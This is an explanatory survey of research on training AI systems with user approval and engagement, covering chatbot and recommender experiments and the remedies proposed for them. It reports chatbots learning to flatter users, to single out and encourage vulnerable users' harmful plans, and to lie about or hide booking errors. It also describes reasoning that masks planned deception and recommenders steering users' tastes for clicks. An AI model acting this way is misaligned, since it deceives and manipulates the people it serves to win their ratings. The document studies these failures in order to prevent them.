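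The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at first. Language models played the users and produced the ratings. In each round, the chatbot talked to these simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled good or bad and so suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

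In these first runs, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. That is plausible for the booking assistant, since no user can see the tool, but much less so for therapy, where many people would value hard truths. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded encouragement. When just 2% did, the chatbot learned to single them out and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

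An invented example shows why so few vulnerable users are enough. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 30% of the time. The other 98% approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 10% of the time. A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets 79.0% approval, and one that encourages only the vulnerable users gets 80.2%. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the difference. But encouragement triples approval among the vulnerable users, and if the chatbot can recognise them, it can encourage them without losing approval from the other 98%.

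The chatbot could recognise vulnerable users from background details in their descriptions, which implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The other users' descriptions implied that they were independent. The chatbot still targeted vulnerable users when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, so any detail that distinguishes the two groups may be enough.

### Remedies that helped or backfired

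Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the chatbots scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the training conversations and remove harmful ones. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. A user would eventually discover that a ticket didn't exist, but might never suspect that the assistant had exaggerated the bad weather to hide an error. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the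 obvious harm, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had missed.

Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, often showed little change after training. When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's. General tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a developer would have to test the chatbot on conversations like those used in training to detect it.

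Reading the chatbot's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. When researchers let a trained chatbot reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while planning to deceive them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

This early result depends on ratings that the researchers designed. They tested no real users, and they admit that the risky-action setting is unrealistic. The experiments show only that if some users reward harmful replies and the chatbot can tell who they are, even a simple training method can teach it to find and exploit them. Later work has tested what real users reward.

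### Hearts from real users

Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on the reactions of people using the Meta AI assistant. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages, so the researchers trained a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how likely a reply is to get one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot on a mixture of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on hearts. Real users sent each version at least a million prompts.

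| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. One user typed gibberish several times and got a warm farewell each time. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. If that ratio held, the extra farewells would account for only about 2 points of the 28-percentage-point rise. Most of the rise probably came from the more cheerful tone that the researchers also found. The rise was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

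The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalized correct refusals. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly describes sycophancy as the chatbot exploiting a link the reward model has learned between agreement and high ratings. Han and colleagues found no targeting of vulnerable users, but they relied on a sentiment classifier and on reading examples, and these methods could easily miss different treatment of a small minority of users.

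A reward model can also be wrong about what users like. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that Meta trained to be engaging in social conversation. For version 12, a reward model preferred the new replies to the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, well above the usual 50% to 65%. Yet in a live test, active users engaged with the chatbot 2.9% less. The developers now aim to keep the preference rate below 65%, which guards against replies that users turn out not to like. The limit doesn't address harmful replies that users do like.

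### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

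OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic model. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on release tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users seemed to like it. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to training. A chatbot that has learned to win approval should do well in such a trial whether or not it helps users.

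OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release over such problems even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

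The rollback shows that sycophancy can reach a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it is weaker evidence that the thumbs reward caused the sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison of the update with and without that reward. The company also thinks ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Approval of risky conversations

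Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three categories:

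- *reality distortion*, where the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them
- *value judgement distortion*, where the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person
- *action distortion*, where the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for example by sending a break-up message the chatbot wrote

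Claude models screened the conversations and rated each category from none to severe. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two categories were rarer, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. At the 0.076% rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

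The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Signs that the harm had happened were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and in some cases acted on them, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some of these users had sent messages drafted by Claude and regretted it. The researchers consider these figures a minimum, since people may not return to say that things went wrong.

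Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average in all three categories. Approval was also above average where users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had made judgements or taken actions against their own values. This was partly because the researchers often identified the latter cases by the user's regret. Users thus seem to give lower ratings when they have noticed the harm, and those who still believe a falsehood have no reason to do so.

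The higher approval of risky conversations doesn't show that riskier replies raise approval. Suppose people in distress approve of 85% of conversations however the chatbot replies, while other people approve of 75%. If most risky conversations involve people in distress, those conversations will get higher ratings even though making a conversation riskier doesn't raise its rating. The same pattern appeared in every subject area, so the mix of subjects doesn't explain it, but users within an area can still differ. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

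Even if users prefer risky replies, training may not reinforce them, because developers combine approval with other signals. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude answer each 32 times, and used the reward model to choose among the answers. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall. So the reward model neither encouraged disempowering replies, as a reward based on thumbs ratings alone might have, nor discouraged them.

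In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether this happened because the models changed, different people began giving ratings, or users became more willing to confide. A direct test of the effect of training would compare two copies of a chatbot, only one of which was rewarded for approval. Han and colleagues made this comparison with real users, but they measured heart reactions, tone, helpfulness and safety, not whether users ended up with false beliefs.

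### Asking after the outcome is known

If users mark down harm once they notice it, a developer could ask for ratings only after users know how things turned out. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones is unethical. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcome instead. The user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, another model predicts the likely outcome, and the user rates the chatbot after seeing that prediction.

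In the main example, a customer is choosing between three televisions and needs one with 8K resolution. None has it, but only the chatbot can see the specifications. A purchase that meets the need is worth up to 1, depending on the price. One that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot claims that one television has 8K resolution and the customer is 90% convinced, they expect the purchase to be worth as much as 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.8, and rate the chatbot highly. An honest answer leads them to buy nothing, which is worth 0. The lie therefore earns a higher rating than honesty if the customer rates the chatbot before learning the outcome, but a lower one if they rate it afterwards, because the purchase was really worth −1.

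This works even if the simulator makes mistakes. If it wrongly reports 8K resolution 20% of the time, the purchase appears to be worth −0.6 on average, which is still worse than buying nothing. The most important condition is that the chatbot's claims can't affect the simulated result, so the developer has to keep the conversation out of the simulator's input.

Liang and colleagues trained small models on ratings from simulated customers. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. Two hundred people then shopped with a chatbot trained on either immediate or delayed ratings.

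| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so immediate approval alone would have given no reason to prefer the honest one. This is also evidence from real people that training on immediate approval can make a chatbot mislead them, although simulated customers gave the ratings used in training.

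In hindsight, users can correct a mistaken belief about the outcome, but they won't notice a problem if the chatbot has changed their standards. If it persuades the customer that 8K resolution doesn't matter, they will be just as pleased after the television arrives. The experiment couldn't detect this because it assigned each customer a fixed requirement. Most of the Claude users who had come to believe conspiracy theories and acted on them still believed them afterwards, so asking them later would probably have brought more approval.

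A rating given after the outcome can also miss a lost opportunity. In the study with real people, those who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot had discouraged them from buying a good television, as the booking assistant discouraged users from taking their trips, they would not have discovered it.

### Rewarding the result of a conversation

A chatbot rewarded for each reply separately has little reason to ask a question, because an answer looks more helpful right away. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply for how the rest of the conversation goes. A language model playing the user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the developer scores the whole exchange:

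reward = task score − length penalty + engagement rating

The task score compares the final result with a reference, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. The length penalty rises with the amount of text the user reads and writes, up to 1. A judge model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Each reply's reward is the average over several simulated continuations.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes one immediately, but its function also removes common words, which the user didn't request. The trained model first asks what the user needs. The complete function scores higher when a judge rates only the first reply, but the question scores much higher when the reward accounts for the next two or three turns, because it leads to code that works.

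Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way and tested it with simulated users.

| Model | Similarity to target document (0 to 100) | Programs passing tests | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained on whole conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

On documents, training raised the similarity score by 1.8 points over prompting alone, while a judge's rating of the conversation's engagingness rose from 62 to 92 out of 100. The scales aren't comparable, but the engagement rating is much closer to a measure of approval than of success. Training also made the model ask for clarification too often. On another set of questions, it asked in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but also in about 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

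The task score protects against both mistaken and manufactured approval, because the reference stays the same whatever the user believes or comes to want. A booking assistant scored by whether the reservation exists would gain nothing by lying or by discouraging the trip. But a fixed reference can lead to lock-in, where the chatbot holds a writer to their original idea. In the therapy-like conversations, nobody could specify the right result in advance.

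Without a reference, the developer has to rely on the user's judgment again, this time at the end of the conversation. This removes the reward for a reply that pleases at first but causes trouble three turns later, but it also gives the chatbot more turns to influence the user's judgment. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

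Wu and colleagues tested their model with 201 people who were writing documents. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the untrained model, and people finished 10.4% sooner. The time saved is an objective benefit, but the writers rated the quality of their own documents. An independent reader who didn't know which chatbot had helped could have judged whether the documents were better or the writers were only more pleased with them.

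## Recommender systems and the user's changing tastes

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or articles a person sees. Developers often reward it for engagement, such as clicks, assuming that people click on what they enjoy. But the system can also get clicks by gradually changing what the person wants over months, just as a chatbot can get approval by changing what its user wants.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender can become more accurate by making better predictions or by changing its users to be easier to predict. People who see more of a topic may come to like it more, and people who are hard to predict may leave. Such changes aren't always bad. A good collision alarm also changes what it predicts, because drivers who hear it avoid the crash.

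In an invented example, a news app shows a user one article in the morning and one in the evening, and the recommender chooses both in advance. At first the user clicks on 60% of calm articles and 40% of angry ones. An angry article in the morning changes their tastes, and by the evening they click on 90% of angry articles and 30% of calm ones. Two calm articles get 0.6 + 0.6, or 1.2 clicks on average, and two angry ones get 0.4 + 0.9, or 1.3. The recommender therefore gets the most clicks by steering the user towards angry articles, although the user first preferred calm ones.

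### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues built a simulation to find out when a learning system exploits changes in its users. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and each step runs as follows:

1. A user arrives. Types with higher loyalty arrive more often.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which article the user will click on and puts one at the top.
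3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests.
4. The loyalty of that user type changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.
5. Its interest in the top article's topic rises by 0.003. The simulation then rescales its interests, so interest in other topics falls.

The recommender thus changes its users whatever it shows them, and the experiment tests whether some training methods make the change larger. Ordinary training adjusts the network to make each prediction more accurate and ignores any effect on later predictions. Making users more predictable could still improve the recommender's later predictions, but ordinary training does not adjust the network to do this.

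The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and copies the best. They ran twenty recommenders, each with its own copy of the users. Every ten steps, the program replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. A recommender that had made its users more predictable tended to score higher, so the program was more likely to copy it.

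With this selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. Some of this could be due to accuracy alone, since an accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with selection changed their users more than the others did, and at low accuracy they changed them less. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners respond to the incentive. The result also held only under simulation settings where the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

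A simpler test gives clearer evidence. An agent plays a repeated game in which cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. Training rewards it for the current round only, so it should never cooperate. Agents almost never cooperated under ordinary training but often did under population-based training with many learners. Q-learning, a standard method that involves no selection between learners, also produced mostly cooperative agents in 10 of 30 runs, though only from specially chosen starting conditions.

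A recommender rewarded for one step at a time may therefore still exploit changes in its users. The same problem could affect *MONA*, which relies on one-step training and an overseer's approval. If a developer trained several such agents and kept those with the best long-run results, the selection could restore the incentive that the training had removed.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from a learner's changes goes to another learner. This largely worked in the repeated game but not in the news simulation.

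### Scoring with the tastes the user would have had

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead changes how the developer scores the recommender. To write a reward for users having the right tastes, a developer would have to decide which tastes or political views people should have. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate state* if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Everything else, such as whether a user comes back to the app, is *robust state*.

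An ordinary recommender can raise its reward through both kinds of state. A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects that don't pass through the delicate state. In the causal diagram, it cuts the arrows that lead into the user's later tastes from the recommender's action and from the robust state. It keeps the arrow from tastes to reward, so the recommender still has to show people things they like. The developer calculates the reward in four steps:

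1. Choose a default action.
2. Work out how the user's tastes would develop if the recommender took the default action.
3. For each action the recommender could take, work out what would happen if the user's tastes developed as in step 2 and everything else responded to the action.
4. Reward the action for the clicks it gets in that calculation.

U(a, Z) is the total reward when the recommender takes action a and the delicate state, here the user's tastes, is Z. Ordinary training maximises U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is the state that action a brings about. The path-specific objective maximises U(a, Z_d), where Z_d is the state that the default action d would bring about. The formal definition also subtracts the reward of the default action, but this baseline is fixed, so the default affects the choice of action only by setting the tastes used in the calculation.

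In the news example, an action is a pair of articles. The table gives the average number of clicks for each pair, first as they would really occur and then as calculated with two possible defaults.

| Morning and evening articles | Real clicks | Tastes as under a calm default | Tastes as under an angry default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, calm | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Calm, angry | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Angry, calm | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
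| Angry, angry | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

With the calm default, the evening article is scored using the tastes the user started with. Two angry articles now score 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.8, and the recommender does best by showing two calm ones. With the angry default, the evening article is scored as if the user will want an angry one whatever they read in the morning. The recommender then chooses a calm article followed by an angry one, which scores 1.5 but actually gets only 1.0 clicks. Either default removes the incentive to change the user, because the evening tastes used in the score don't depend on the morning article. But a badly chosen default makes the recommender choose articles for tastes the user doesn't have.

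A recommender that chooses its articles one at a time can also respond to changes it had no reason to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants an ice cream. If it takes the long path, the ice cream melts and is worth 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent would have to push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path.

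The researchers also had the agent move at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. When that happened, it took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. Taking advantage of the accident looks callous, but the equivalent behavior is sensible for a recommender. If a user has come to like gardening for reasons other than the recommender's influence, it should show them gardening articles.

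The paper suggests three ways to estimate how the delicate state, here the user's tastes, would develop by default. A developer can simulate a trusted policy, such as a recommender that picks at random, apply a rule for how tastes usually change, or assume that they stay the same. Everitt and colleagues had earlier proposed rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted from the user's original preferences, which is an example of the third method.

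### Path-specific scores in the news simulation

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a slightly modified version of Krueger's simulation, with 100 runs of 2,000 steps each. They treated the users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by giving good service. They changed only the score that decides which recommenders the program copies, so that it measured how well each recommender would do if its users' interests had developed as they would under the default.

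All three ways of setting the default reduced the change in users' interests by similar amounts, and simulating a random recommender worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as quickly as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced the change in interests at first but had increased it by the end of training. The researchers explain that swapping slows early learning but later makes the recommenders more accurate, which changes users' interests more.

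Users' interests still changed considerably under every method. They changed somewhat even when the recommender chose at random, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender speeds up the change by showing each user the same topics more often. The path-specific score reduced the extra change caused by selection, but it couldn't prevent the change that comes from showing users what they like.

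### Tastes that shift without an incentive

Removing an incentive makes a recommender safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed the right way in the right places but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet.

Without stability, the recommender can still shift the user's tastes, even though it gets no credit for the shift. Suppose the user in the news example starts out clicking on angry articles 65% of the time, not 40%. With the calm default, two angry articles now score 1.3 and two calm ones still score 1.2, so the recommender shows the angry ones. The user then comes to click on angry articles 90% of the time.

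Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable, because most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, relevant experiment on 4,965 people in the United States who used the social network X. The researchers randomly assigned each person to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in 2023.

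About 1,200 of these people had used the chronological feed before. The table compares those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 5.2 higher |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | 4.7 higher |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 5.5 higher |
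| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 7.4 higher |

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had used it before. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. Turning the algorithm on or off didn't clearly change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

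The experiment doesn't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts, so it isn't evidence that X's system had learned to change people's politics. But whether or not it had, some users' opinions shifted within weeks, and turning the algorithm off doesn't seem to reverse such shifts quickly. Opinions on current issues therefore seem too easily changed for a developer to protect them just by removing the system's incentive to change them.

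A recommender can also prolong a temporary change in users' behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a campaign for a social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, the recommender learned from this behaviour and adjusted their feeds, and engagement remained different after the campaign ended.

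Neither field experiment compared a recommender that had an incentive to change its users with one that didn't. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that platform policies and short observation periods limit tests on real users, while simulations depend on their assumptions. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models played 50 users browsing a film service that recommended only action and horror. As they browsed, these simulated users tended to rate the two genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages, and most other genres lower. This resembles a known effect of repeated exposure on people, but a language model may just be continuing a pattern in its text, and the researchers call for more validation.

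### What the developer has to know

The path-specific calculation requires a causal model of the user, and developers usually can't learn all of it from experiments. In the news example they could, because the morning article affects evening clicks only through the user's tastes. The developer can show some users a calm article in the morning and an angry one in the evening, then measure how often they click on the angry one. This gives the click rate for users whose tastes haven't changed.

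Suppose the morning article also introduces a story that continues in the evening. Knowing the story makes the user more likely to click on the next instalment and also changes their tastes. The developer needs to know how a user would behave if they had read the first instalment but had the tastes of someone who hadn't. No such user exists, so randomising the articles can't provide the answer. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify the effects their method needs, except for effects over a single step. A developer can calculate the others in a simulator or by making further assumptions, which may be wrong.

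*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how a wrong assumption can restore manipulation. In its example, a mobile game's matching system earns reward when players buy expensive items, and it matches new players with stronger opponents. A player who loses to someone with a flashy mace comes to overrate the mace, though a cheaper sword is just as good, and also starts to learn how to fight with a mace. The developer has the system predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the items had not changed.

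In the system's data, opinion and skill always change together, so a model that attributes the purchases to opinion fits the data as well as one that attributes them to skill. The opinion model predicts that players with their old opinion will buy the sword, while the skill model predicts that they will still buy the mace. A system that uses the skill model will keep matching new players with mace fighters despite the developer's change.

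Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting clicks with a model trained on posts that users saw individually, so that the effect of earlier posts isn't built into the prediction. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post objects that learning from only one post per user would leave much less useful data, which might make the recommendations much worse.

The choice of default also needs a justification. Assuming that tastes stay as they are isn't neutral, because a recommender may already have shaped them. In the X experiment, 76% of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed when it began. If a developer had treated their opinions at that point as the originals, the calculation would have preserved any effect the algorithm had already had. A random recommender avoids favouring any one kind of post, but what it shows depends on what people publish, so on a platform full of angry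 posts it would still show mostly angry posts.

### When the aim is to change the person

A path-specific objective also removes credit for good changes. If the choice were between easy tunes and a demanding piece of music, instead of calm and angry articles, and a student enjoyed the demanding piece only after the first lesson, the method would recommend easy tunes for both lessons. If a designer treated a student's knowledge as delicate, a tutor would get no reward for teaching, because the reward would be based on how a student would do on a test after learning only what the default lesson teaches.

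Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, demonstrate the problem in a small game. A sender knows whether a number is 0, 1 or 2, and a receiver bets on the number after seeing the sender's message. The sender usually earns reward when the bet is right, but 10% of the time it earns more if the receiver bets on a particular wrong number. The sender learned to mislead the receiver in those cases under ordinary training. When it was trained instead with a path-specific objective that cut the path through the receiver's decision, no message affected its reward, so the sender learned nothing and its messages gave the receiver no information.

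They also tried *shielding*, in which the training program checks each new policy for deception and adopts it only if it passes. With shielding, the sender learned to report the number honestly every time. The program counted a policy as deceptive if the sender intentionally influenced the receiver's decision and the receiver ended up with a false belief that the sender didn't share. The check covered every possible situation, which is feasible only in a tiny game, and training had to start from a policy already known to be safe.

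Shielding suits a tutor better because it prohibits one kind of influence and allows the rest. But a recommender can change someone's tastes by showing them true articles, and a check for false beliefs would not detect that change. A designer could instead treat only part of the person as delicate, such as a student's political opinions but not their knowledge of history. However, history lessons change both, so the designer would again have to separate two effects that occur together.

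### Penalising shifts in taste

A developer can also estimate how a recommender will change people's preferences and penalise changes that look suspicious. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using a model of users learned from records of what earlier recommenders showed them and what they chose.

The model estimates a user's current preferences from their history. A fixed formula uses these preferences to predict what the user will choose from the next list of recommendations, and training improves the estimate by comparing the prediction with the real choice. To test a new recommender before releasing it, the developer has the model predict a choice from the new recommender's list, adds that choice to the history, and repeats. This forecasts how the user's preferences would change under the new recommender.

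The researchers don't try to define a bad change. They list a few *safe shifts*, ways for preferences to develop that they trust not to be very harmful, and penalise departures from them. One is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur under a random recommender, which they use to approximate how people would develop if they could see everything on offer and choose freely. The recommender's score is then the sum of three values for the items the user picks:

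score = value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by preferences under a random recommender

The first term still rewards the recommender for changing the user, so a large enough gain can outweigh the rest. In the news example, suppose the user's initial tastes are the only safe shift. Two calm articles score 1.2 by current tastes and 1.2 by initial ones, or 2.4, while two angry ones score 1.3 + 0.8, or 2.1. If the changed tastes last and the app shows ten more articles after the first, showing only calm articles scores 6.6 + 6.6, or 13.2, while showing only angry ones scores 9.4 + 4.4, or 13.8. The path-specific score with a calm default would still be higher for the calm articles, at 6.6 to 4.4.

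Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users who gradually adopt preferences they expect the recommender to satisfy. They designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences choose more predictably, which gives a recommender an incentive to shift users toward those preferences. Some of their recommenders maximised the score at each step, and others planned ahead.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under a random recommender | Total |
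|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things they would have found worthless by their initial preferences. The one-step recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, planning ahead produced the highest total but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise this total, so a higher total alone doesn't show that users are better off. Better evidence is that users' preferences stayed closer to the safe shifts.

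These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. When the researchers trained on the learned model instead, the penalty worked almost as well, with a total of 15.52. But the model overestimated the total for the recommender without a penalty, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked that recommender below the penalised one, so a developer comparing the two would have chosen correctly. A developer who looked only at the unpenalised recommender would have underestimated the harm.

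Like a path-specific objective, the penalty has trouble with teaching, because a student who comes to love difficult music departs from both safe shifts. It also fails to protect a user who already prefers the angry articles, since these score well by the initial preferences too. The forecast can still help there, because it shows how people's preferences are likely to change whether or not the recommender has an incentive to change them. Its accuracy for real people is unknown, since Carroll and colleagues tested it only on simulated users. They expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, which would take much more varied data to capture.

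## Rewarding an assistant for a person's control over the future

Path-specific objectives and penalties on shifts in taste both depend on a model of what people want. A developer can try to avoid needing such a model by rewarding the assistant for how much a person can bring about, whatever they want. The usual measure is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed in *Empowerment* as a universal measure of control. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about later states of the world.

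### Control measured in bits

The empowerment of an agent in state s is

E(s) = maximum over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the later state, and p(a) is the probability of each action. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes and 1 bit for two. The first term is the uncertainty about the later state before anyone knows the action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they know it.

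Suppose a drinks machine has four buttons, each for a different drink. If a person presses all four equally often, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which drink they will get. Knowing which button they pressed removes all of it, so their empowerment is 2 − 0, or 2 bits. If two buttons give tea and two give coffee, their empowerment is 1 bit. If the machine ignores the buttons and picks one of four drinks at random, knowing the button removes none of the uncertainty, so their empowerment is 2 − 2, or 0 bits. Unreliable buttons fall in between. With two buttons that each give the right drink 90% of the time and the other drink otherwise, their empowerment is 0.53 bits.

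Because the formula takes the maximum over p(a), empowerment doesn't depend on what the person usually does. Someone who presses "coffee" every morning still has 2 bits of empowerment at the first machine. The developer has to choose a horizon, the number of steps within which the person's actions can take effect. If the horizon is longer than one step, A stands for a sequence of actions.

### The case for rewarding control

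A helper that maximises a person's empowerment doesn't have to guess their goal. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, argue that this makes empowerment a useful general guide for robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey laws such as never harming a human, but real robots struggle to interpret words like "harm", and even lawyers disagree about what harm covers. A robot can maximise empowerment without interpreting such words. It also has a reason to protect the person, because a dead person can't affect anything and so has zero empowerment.

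In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but doesn't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because they can then walk past. This holds only when the person is close enough to get through within the horizon. Their empowerment is low when the robot stands right beside them, because it gets in their way. The same formula therefore favours both removing an obstacle and keeping a distance, without a rule for either.

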